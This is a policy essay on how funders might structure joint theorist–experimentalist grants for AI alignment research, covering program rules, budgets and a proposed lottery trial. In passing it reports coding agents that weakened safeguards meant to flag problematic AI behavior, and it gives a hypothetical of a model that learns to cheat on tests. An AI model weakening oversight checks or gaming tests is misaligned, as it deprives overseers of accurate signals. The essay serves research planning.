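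This weakens the case for a rule based on expertise, because a pair can have the right skills and still be unable to run the decisive experiment. A funder can sometimes solve the problem without asking for a partner, by buying access or negotiating it for everyone it funds.

### When one person can do both jobs

Few neuroscience theorists can operate on a mouse, but alignment theorists who study learning often write code already and can train a small AI model on a rented computer. Scientists who can do both theory and experiments are therefore probably much more common in alignment. CRCNS accepted such scientists working alone in 2002 but later excluded them. In alignment, requiring two investigators would often just add an unneeded colleague.

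This is less true of newcomers from distant fields. UK AISI wants to recruit specialists in subjects such as game theory and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. It estimated in 2025 that the problems already known could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. Someone who has spent a career proving theorems may not know how to train a large AI model or which of its failures are ordinary bugs. These newcomers resemble the physicists the Sloan Foundation placed in neuroscience laboratories, and they have more to gain from a partner than a machine learning researcher does.

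### What AI agents can do

AI agents now do part of the experimentalist's job. OpenAI measured how much in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents affect its research. In October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

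From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent at writing code to run finished AI models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to give agents, which could explain part of the improvement.

A theorist could already use such agents to run a simple first test, which weakens the case for pairing theorists with experimentalists who would mainly supply labor. But OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, and a theorist new to experiments lacks that judgment too. For example, a theorist who saw only the test score might not have noticed that an agent had averaged away much of the activity in shared mouse recordings.

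Agents can also do theory, so an experimentalist may need a theorist less than before. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal AI model, many of them with formal versions. The Rundown AI reported that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An alignment experimentalist with no training in proofs might get a theorem from an agent quickly but be slow to see that one of its assumptions has nothing to do with real AI models, an error that a proof checker would not catch.

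Delegating experiments to an AI agent carries a risk in alignment that it doesn't in neuroscience, because the agent may have the same faults as the system it is testing. OpenAI said in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. UK AISI had already made it a priority to understand when handing work to AI systems could undermine alignment research. This risk is a good reason to have a second person who can check the experiments, whether or not that person is named on the application.

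These differences make it more valuable for alignment theorists and experimentalists to influence each other, but less clear that they need a joint grant to do it. The case for requiring a joint grant is strongest when the theorist is new to AI, the experiment is too complicated to delegate, and neither partner could do the other's job.

### What recent alignment calls asked for

UK AISI launched two grant programs in 2025, the Alignment Project and the smaller Challenge Fund, which also covers subjects such as cyberattacks. Schmidt Sciences had two calls with deadlines in May 2026. One was for its Science of Trustworthy AI program. The other, listed as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, was for a pilot program on detecting and reducing deceptive behavior in AI models.

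| Call | Date | Money per project | Position on joint proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Deadline 10 September 2025 | £50,000–£1 million | Encouraged where applicable |
| Challenge Fund | Opened 5 March 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 | No stated requirement |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Deadline 17 May 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | Preferred |
| Interpretability pilot | Deadline 26 May 2026 | $300,000–$1 million | Open to individuals and teams |

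The Alignment Project began as a £15 million fund and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, averaging about £450,000 each. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

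UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave collaboration a minor role. It listed interdisciplinary or cross-sector work as the last point under innovation, one of five criteria for a first application. Applicants had to name any key collaborators but did not need to have any. A theorist could apply to prove a theorem, and an experimentalist could apply separately to test an assumption behind it.

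This fit the institute's strategy. Its alignment team takes a proposed method, such as debate, and sketches the full argument a developer would need to show that the method is safe. The gaps in that argument become separate research problems, and the team says people can solve most of them without waiting for progress on the others. The funder's own researchers thus do much of the work of bringing theory and experiment together, which in CRCNS was supposed to be done by the two partners on a grant.

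A good theorist can therefore start without finding a partner in an unfamiliar field. But the plan depends heavily on whether the institute's team divided the problem correctly. If a theorist proves a result under an assumption that an experimentalist on another grant has found to be false, someone has to notice the conflict. The team wrote that the connections between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot.

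The institute did provide a possible link between projects. Each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors then judged it. A sponsor who knew both the theory and the experiments could have told an applicant which assumption most needed testing. Funded projects were also to receive their money monthly, after reporting on milestones, so the institute can notice a stalled project sooner than NSF can with annual reports.

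Schmidt Sciences gave collaboration more weight, announcing that it would prefer proposals from "collaborations among multiple PIs and labs", though individuals could still apply. It did not ask for collaborations to include both a theorist and an experimentalist, so two laboratories that both test AI models could qualify for the preference.

Another Schmidt Sciences condition does more to bring theory into experimental work. The funder warned that proposals for new tests of AI models would be uncompetitive without a credible argument that the tests were valid, for example that they would predict later behavior or still work after developers had trained models to do well on them. An experimentalist could write that argument alone, but would have to think about why the test should work before getting funding. Schmidt Sciences also wanted applicants to explain what everyone would learn if the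 project failed.

Schmidt Sciences was considering grouping together research projects on overseeing AI systems more capable than people. It could then match scientists after reading all the applications, when it would know much more than they did about who was working on what. But the scientists would not have chosen each other or planned their work around each other's.

Schmidt Sciences offered computing, software engineers and credits for using companies' AI models. Amazon's cloud computing business provided up to £5 million in credits for the Alignment Project, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that supports the project. Split evenly among 60 projects, the full £5 million would be about £83,000 each, which could pay for many small experiments but not for training anything close to the strongest AI models.

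### An NSF program that required both sides

NSF's Formal Methods in the Field program had a stricter rule than CRCNS ever had. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a computer system should do and proving that it does so. NSF complained that formal methods researchers and builders of practical systems worked largely independently. Many methods rested on unrealistic assumptions, and many practical systems were not guaranteed to be correct. Machine learning was an eligible practical field from the 2018 call onward, so some research close to alignment could probably have qualified.

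NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* call, for deadlines from 2024 to 2026, required each research project to have at least one PI or co-PI focusing on formal methods and at least one focusing on another area of computing. NSF expected to make about nine of these awards a year, each worth up to $1 million over up to four years. That is at most $250,000 a year for a four-year project, similar to a large CRCNS grant.

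NSF backed up the rule in several ways:

- Applicants had to submit a collaboration plan of up to three pages, and NSF returned proposals without one.
- The plan had to define success for both sides and explain how the investigators would measure it.
- Reviewers had to consider whether the project was likely to make fundamental contributions to both fields.
- At least one investigator from each side had to attend the annual meeting.

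CRCNS did not require both partners to attend its meeting or to say what would count as success for each. NSF's rule made it harder for one side to merely serve the other by excluding projects that mainly advanced one field, theoretical projects with no realistic application, and practical projects that used existing methods without adding to the theory.

A rule like this could exclude valuable alignment research. An experimentalist who showed that a key assumption of prover-estimator debate was false would have helped the theorists a great deal, but might not have produced a new theorem or a better AI system. Reviewers could reasonably have called the project one-sided. NSF also excluded research focused on protecting systems against specific attacks.

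The program is now archived, and its last listed deadline was 17 February 2026. Its rules show that a funder can define two sides and require both, but they are not evidence that the resulting pairs did better work. The program also barred people whose main job was at a company from serving as PIs, co-PIs or other senior staff. That rule would be a particular problem in alignment because it would exclude from those roles the experimentalists with the best access to the strongest AI models.

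## Designing a joint theory–experiment grant for alignment

A funder that wants alignment theorists and experimentalists to influence each other should reserve a minority of its money for pairs and leave the rest open to anyone. Each pair would start with a one-year pilot and agree to respond to each other's results by fixed dates. Pairs would then compete for a larger award, judged partly on the quality of those responses. The neuroscience programs offer some support for these choices, but none compared its rules with an alternative, so much of the design is a matter of judgement. A funder could try it with $10 million, though the trial would give only limited evidence about whether it works.

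### Requiring a pair or rewarding one

A funder could require both a theorist and an experimentalist, much as NSF required one expert from each side in its Formal Methods in the Field program. It could merely prefer joint proposals, as Schmidt Sciences did in 2026. Or it could fund theorists and experimentalists separately and rely on them to read each other's papers.

There is a good case for funding theorists and experimentalists separately. A panel can then pick the best of each, even if they may not want to work together. Each can also work at their own speed, which matters when a proof takes two years and a test of one of its assumptions takes a week. A theorist with a simple prediction can often test it with an AI agent, without an experimentalist. Nobody has shown that required partnerships produce better research. In Switzerland, winning a joint grant had no clear effect on the number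 of papers or citations.

The best argument for separate grants may be that they keep the experimentalist independent of the theorist. An experimentalist who shares a grant with a theorist, and hopes to share another, has a reason to want the theory to pass its tests that a stranger with separate funding does not have. If a developer might one day cite a theorem as evidence that a powerful AI system is safe, the harshest test is the most useful, and the theorist's partner may not be the right person to run it.

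Open calls also attract some projects that combine theory and experiment, without requiring it. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three winners from the Alignment Project's first round. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts an AI model during training. Their optimizer follows a known probability distribution, which should make the outcome of training easier to predict, and they plan to test it at a meaningful scale. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, with colleagues, are modeling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and what it should remember or forget. If none of those colleagues runs experiments, a strict rule requiring theorists and experimentalists to work together would have excluded the project or made the economists recruit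 an experimentalist before they knew what to test.

Theorists and experimentalists on separate grants don't have to respond to each other's work. If an experimentalist shows that a theorem's main assumption fails in practice, the theorist may be busy with another proof by then and can ignore the result. A theorist can also state an assumption without ever learning that nobody can test it in that form. A joint grant is worth its extra cost when it makes the partners respond to each other, which is more likely when one partner is new to AI or the experiment is hard to delegate.

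The case for funding theorists and experimentalists separately is good enough that most of the money should go to separate grants. A quarter of the budget would be a reasonable start for pairs, though no evidence supports that share or any other. A preference for pairs within a single call is probably the worst option, because every applicant can improve their chances by naming a partner. If pairs have their own call, researchers who don't want a partner can apply to the other one.

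### One person with both skills

CRCNS at first accepted researchers who could do both theory and experiments, but later excluded them. Such researchers are ideal for a funder that wants integrated research, but they don't help a funder that wants to connect two groups who rarely work together.

A funder that also runs an open call can direct researchers who work well alone to it, but only if their chances of funding there are about as good as in the joint call. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or less than 7.5 percent. If a joint call funded 30 percent, researchers who could easily work alone would add partners they didn't need to improve their odds. The funder should publish both success rates and move money between the calls when the rates diverge. If it runs only the joint call, it should let one person fill both the theorist and experimentalist roles.

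### A model entry rule

The rule for the joint call could read:

1. Each application names two people, a theory lead and an experiment lead. The theory lead has published a proof or a mathematical model in any field. The experiment lead has published an experiment on trained AI models.
2. The theory lead makes a prediction about trained AI models that the proposed experiment could prove wrong. The prediction may concern a single assumption of a larger theory.
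3. Both leads explain what they will do next if the prediction holds and if it fails.
4. Each lead controls at least 30 percent of the budget, not counting computing, unless an employer covers that lead's costs.
5. Nobody leads more than one application.
6. Employees of AI companies may be leads, but no employer may block publication of the results.
7. Staff return applications that break these rules. The panel judges everything else.

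A complexity theorist who has never trained an AI model could apply with an engineer who has not written a proof since college, but two researchers who both test AI models could not apply together, however good their tests. Staff could check most of the rules in a few minutes. Checking the second rule requires some knowledge of the subject, so staff should return an application for breaking it only when the application contains no prediction.

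The most serious objection to this rule is that it excludes theory that nobody can test yet. A proof about AI systems far stronger than today's may be what alignment needs, yet its author may have nothing to offer an experimentalist for years. Letting applicants test a single assumption helps in some cases. For example, a theorist working on debate could test whether an AI model's reasons for an answer are independent of each other, without testing the full theorem. The remaining cases need the open call, so a funder that can't afford one should not adopt this rule.

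### How strangers meet before the deadline

Unless the funder helps new collaborators find each other, most applications will come from people who already know each other. The method with the best evidence is to hold a meeting before the deadline, as in the Harvard experiment.

Some details of that experiment are worth copying. Boudreau and colleagues report that each scientist first submitted a statement of up to 250 words, which the organizers turned into a poster. Each poster answered three questions in up to 300 characters apiece: what the scientist was asking, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed. At an alignment meeting, the last answer could be the most useful, because theorists could describe an experiment they can't run and experimentalists could describe a result they can't explain.

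The Harvard organizers also told participants that reviewers would not know who was on each team, so nobody had a reason to choose a partner to impress the reviewers. They offered $2,000 prizes for early ideas and did not require a plan at that stage. A similar prize could pay two strangers to spend a few days on a toy version of their project, where they would learn more about each other than they would by talking.

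The funder should group people by problem, because the Harvard effect came mostly from scientists who already worked in the same clinical area. Theorists and experimentalists interested in debate would meet in one room, and those interested in deception in another. At least one lead from each application should be required to attend. How long to leave between the meeting and the deadline is a judgement, but three months seems safer than Harvard's five weeks for a mathematician and an engineer who have never met and may live far apart.

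### A coordination plan with dates for replies

The coordination plan for an alignment grant should cover what the CRCNS plan does and also set dates by which each partner must respond to the other's results.

In a hypothetical project, a theorist and an experimentalist study when a trained model will generalize wrongly, that is, apply the wrong lesson from its training to new situations. A company trains an AI model to write software and rewards it when its code passes a set of tests. In nearly all the training examples, code that passes also does what the user wanted, so the model could learn either to pass tests or to do what users want. If it learns only to pass tests, it will cheat on new tasks where the two goals differ. The theorist predicts that models of any size will learn the wrong goal if fewer than 2 percent of the training examples penalize cheating. The experimentalist can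 test this prediction by training small models.

Their plan might fit on one page:

**Question.** Does the share of training examples that penalize cheating determine whether a model cheats on new tasks?

**Roles.** The theorist decides what the theory predicts, and the experimentalist decides how to train the models and measure cheating. If they disagree about whether a result contradicts the prediction, each writes down their view, and a third scientist they both chose at the start comments on the disagreement.

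| By the end of | Theorist | Experimentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Sends the funder a dated prediction: below 2 percent, models of all four sizes will cheat on most new tasks. | Confirms that the planned experiment could contradict it. |
| Month 4 | Visits for two weeks during training. | Trains 40 models and shares every result, including failed runs. |
| Month 5 | **Replies to the results:** keeps, narrows or abandons the theory, and makes a new prediction. | Answers questions about the data. |
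| Month 6 | Answers questions about the new prediction. | **Replies to the new prediction:** agrees to test it, or explains why not and proposes a better test. |
| Month 9 | Visits for two weeks. | Trains 20 more models and shares every result. |
| Month 10 | Replies to the second set of results. | Says which experiment should come next and why. |
| Month 11 | Writes a two-page account with the experimentalist of what each of them changed. | Writes the account with the theorist. |

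**Budget.** The total budget is $150,000, with $60,000 for each side, $8,000 for four weeks of visits, and $22,000 for computing. The computing money covers 60 training runs at $300 each and $4,000 for tests on commercial models.

**Late replies.** If a reply is more than 30 days late, the funder holds back further payments until it arrives.

Such a grant could attract nominal partners who want only the money, but these replies are harder to fake than a monthly call. Even if two such partners could write the replies in an afternoon, they would have to do so several times, about specific results, knowing that a panel would read them before deciding on a second award. They would also find it awkward to explain why a failed prediction had changed nothing.

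A theorist could also use a subtler trick, starting with a weak prediction so that the later revision looks impressive. The panel can guard against this by asking, before the project starts, whether anyone would be surprised if the prediction failed.

The one-month deadline for a reply is also a judgement call. A theorist may need much longer to repair a proof, so the reply should need only to say which step the result has undermined and what the theorist will try next.

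Coordination under this plan takes about 5 percent of the money for visits and perhaps two or three weeks of each partner's year for meetings and written replies. The visits are probably worth paying for when the partners live far apart, given how much trouble distance caused in the NSF projects that Cummings and Kiesler studied. Partners in the same building should be able to drop the visits and spend the money on research.

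### Who sits on the panel

A funder could have applications reviewed by alignment generalists, specialists from each side, or its own staff. It should assign each application at least one theorist and one experimentalist as reviewers, which CRCNS never guaranteed. This is a sensible precaution, although the Australian study couldn't show that ordinary reviewers treat broad proposals unfairly.

Both reviewers should judge whether the experiment could change the theory and whether a changed theory could change the next experiment. Otherwise, they might not assess how the theory and the experiment connect.

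Like Harvard's reviewers, the panel could first read the prediction and the proposed test without the applicants' names, then see the names and decide whether these two people could do the work. This would reduce favoritism but not eliminate it, because reviewers in such a small field will often guess who wrote an application. Anyone who has helped applicants with their proposal should stay off the panel, just as UK AISI kept its Research Sponsors separate from its judges.

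Applications should be short, because most of the work on them produces no grant. If 67 pairs applied and each partner spent two weeks on the application, they would spend 268 weeks in total, more than five years of one person's work, and 47 of the pairs would get no grant. Some of that time would go to useful planning, as the Swiss results suggest, but filling in administrative detail would not be useful. A five-page application and the one-page plan should be enough for a one-year pilot.

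### Who supplies models and computing

Applicants can pay for computing from their grant, or get it from the funder or a partner at an AI company. In 2024, NSF began letting CRCNS applicants request cloud computing in a separate document of up to two pages, with a justification and an estimated cost. They had to leave that cost out of the NSF budget. Investigators who already had a grant could also ask. Researchers therefore did not have to predict all their computing needs before their first experiment, or choose between computing and a salary.

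An alignment funder should copy this if it can get credits from a cloud company, as the Alignment Project did. In the cheating project, the $22,000 for computing could then pay for more of the experimentalist's time. Without credits, the funder will have to keep the pilots small or fund fewer of them.

Access to the strongest AI models is harder to arrange. A funder can negotiate for all its pairs at once, which is fairer than relying on each theorist's personal contacts at AI companies. But a company could withdraw access after a pair gets an embarrassing result about its methods, or retire a model halfway through a project for ordinary business reasons. Pairs should run their main test on openly released models that they can keep, and use company models to check whether the result holds for stronger ones.

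The Alignment Project also offers each project an expert researcher "to bounce ideas off throughout", according to UK AISI. That would be particularly useful to a pair who are both new to alignment. But it takes up time the experts could spend on their own research, so it may not be worth providing for every pilot.

### Earning a second award

A funder could renew successful pilots automatically, send the pairs to its open call or hold a separate competition for them. Automatic renewal gives partners little reason to take their replies seriously. In the open call, the pairs might face the kind of ordinary panel that CRCNS grantees feared. A separate competition with the same kind of mixed panel is probably best.

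The panel should read the dated predictions, the replies and the final two-page account. A pair whose prediction failed should still be able to win a second award. If models in the cheating project learned the right goal with only 0.5 percent of examples penalizing cheating, and the theorist worked out why, that would be a better reason to fund the pair again than a vague prediction that came true. The panel would also have to decide whether the next experiment justified more than three times as much money. Some pilots will answer their question completely, and those pairs should be able to stop without anyone treating the project as a failure.

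The $10 million could pay for the following:

| Item | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pilots | 20 | $150,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Two-year follow-on awards | 12 | $500,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Meeting before the deadline, for 80 people | 1 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Prizes for early ideas | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Meetings for grant holders | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Review of pilots and follow-on awards | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
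| Evaluation, including interviews with 40 pairs | 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Outside scientists' repeats of important experiments | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$10,000,000** |

The last six lines are rough guesses that total $1 million, excluding the salaries of the funder's staff. The $100,000 for each meeting of grant holders is about twice NSF's *2025 CRCNS Principal Investigators Meeting* award because it includes the investigators' travel. Having outsiders repeat the experiments partly addresses the objection that a partner may not test the theory hard enough.

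The number of follow-on awards is based on the BRAIN Initiative's exploratory teams, 59 percent of which advanced to a full award. At that rate, 20 pilots would lead to about 12 awards. But Bader and colleagues calculated the rate from only 17 teams, so the true rate for such teams could plausibly be between about 33 and 82 percent. For 20 pilots, that would mean 7 to 16 awards, costing $3.5 million to $8 million. The BRAIN teams also had three years to produce results, while the pilots would have one.

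The 59 percent is therefore useful for planning but shouldn't become a quota. Once the funder has set aside $6 million, it can make at most 12 awards and will feel some pressure to make all 12. It should announce in advance that any money left over will go to the open call, which would receive $2.5 million if only seven pilots deserved to continue.

### Choosing the pilots by lottery

To find out whether the pilots helped, the funder could ask its panel for 40 fundable proposals, fund 20 of them at random, and follow all 40 pairs. Since chance alone would decide who got the money, any large difference between the groups would probably be due to the program.

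Funders already use such lotteries. At the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, scholars check which small-grant applications meet a quality threshold, and the winners are then drawn at random from those. NERC (2025), Britain's funder of environmental science, found that a partial lottery may have reduced bias in one of its programs, but the difference was small and depended heavily on the outcome of the draw. NERC also noted that panel members save time because they don't have to rank the applications near the cutoff. A draw can't correct bias in the earlier decision about which applications are good enough, so the alignment panel would still need both theorists and experimentalists.

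The funder might need anywhere from 67 to more than 300 applications to find 40 fundable ones. About 60 percent of British Academy applications pass the threshold, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, and at that rate 67 would be enough. But the Alignment Project shortlisted only 101 of its 800 or more applications, and at that rate the funder would need more than 300. The lottery might attract applicants. The British Academy received about 600 applications before it introduced a lottery and more than 1,100 in a recent round, though other changes may have contributed.

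Suppose that 70 percent of the funded pairs later work together, compared with 40 percent of the unfunded ones. That is 14 pairs against 8, a gap of 30 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = √0.0225 = 0.15,

or 15 points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 59 points. The money might have had almost no effect, or it might have been responsible for most of the collaboration.

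Even that is slightly optimistic, because the formula is only approximate for such small groups. If the grants made no difference and 22 of the 40 pairs would work together anyway, the draw alone would produce a gap of at least 30 points, in either direction, about 11 percent of the time.

The true effect is also likely to be smaller. Ayoubi and colleagues estimated the effect of winning a Swiss grant at only 17 points, which would be barely larger than the standard error in a program with 20 pairs in each group. Pairs of strangers might depend more on the money than the Swiss applicants did, since many of those applicants had published together before, but a gap of 30 points is still optimistic.

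A trial in New Zealand had the same problem. Since 2013, the country's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery after reviewers draw up a shortlist. A study involving HERC, a health economics research center at Oxford, followed 88 of the applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the plausible range was from 33% fewer to 39% more. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive but the study an important proof of concept.

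*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) recommends that a trial have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect it is testing for, if that is feasible. With 20 pairs in each group, the chance of detecting a 30-point gap is about 50 percent at best. Reaching 90 percent would take about 56 pairs in each group for a 30-point gap and about 180 for a 17-point gap. Three similar rounds would provide enough pairs to detect the 30-point gap, whether one funder ran all three or three funders each ran one with the same rules and measures. Hardly any funder could afford enough pairs to detect the 17-point gap.

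Following more unfunded pairs is a cheaper way to improve precision. If the panel found 80 fundable proposals and the funder drew 20, comparing those 20 with the other 60 would cut the standard error from 15 points to 12. Even an unlimited number of unfunded pairs could not bring it below about 10, because there would still be only 20 funded pairs.

The lottery would still be worth running. If the panel can't reliably judge which fundable proposals are better, choosing among them at random loses very little, and the funder can combine the results with those of later rounds. If the panel is sure that two or three proposals are exceptional, the funder could award those directly, but it would then have to leave them out of the comparison, which would seriously weaken the comparison in a program this small.

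### What to measure

Papers and citations don't show whether either partner influenced the other, so the evaluators should use other measures. Stafford and colleagues stress the importance of choosing the target outcome and how to measure it before the trial starts. Otherwise a disappointed funder can search through many results until it finds a good one.

The main measure could be whether the pair worked together on theory and experiment after the program's money ran out. The follow-on awards would pay 12 of the 20 funded pairs to continue, so evaluators who measured during those awards would count sixty percent of the funded group as collaborating even if they were only finishing what they had promised. The evaluators would therefore have to look at the year after the follow-on awards ended, more than four years after the pilots began.

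That is a very long time in AI, so the second measure should come sooner. Eighteen months after the draw, interviewers could ask all 40 pairs whether anyone had run the test they proposed, and whether the result had changed what either person did next. Scientists who didn't know which pairs had won could then judge the answers. If most of the unfunded pairs had run their tests anyway, perhaps with AI agents, the funder would have good reason to doubt that the pilots were needed.

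Unfunded pairs have little reason to answer questions from a funder that turned them down, so the evaluation budget should include a payment of perhaps $2,500 for each pair. Interviewers should also ask whether the pairs found money elsewhere. If half of them did, a small gap between funded and unfunded pairs might mean only that alignment money was easy to get.

This lottery would test whether the program helps pairs who have already formed, but not whether funding them jointly is better than funding them separately. To test that, the funder could give 20 of the same 40 pairs a joint pilot and give each theorist and experimentalist in the other 20 pairs $75,000, with no obligation to work together or reply to each other. The pilots would then cost $6 million, leaving enough for only six follow-on awards. The groups would be just as small and the results just as uncertain, but a funder seriously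 considering a permanent rule might find this the better use of its money.
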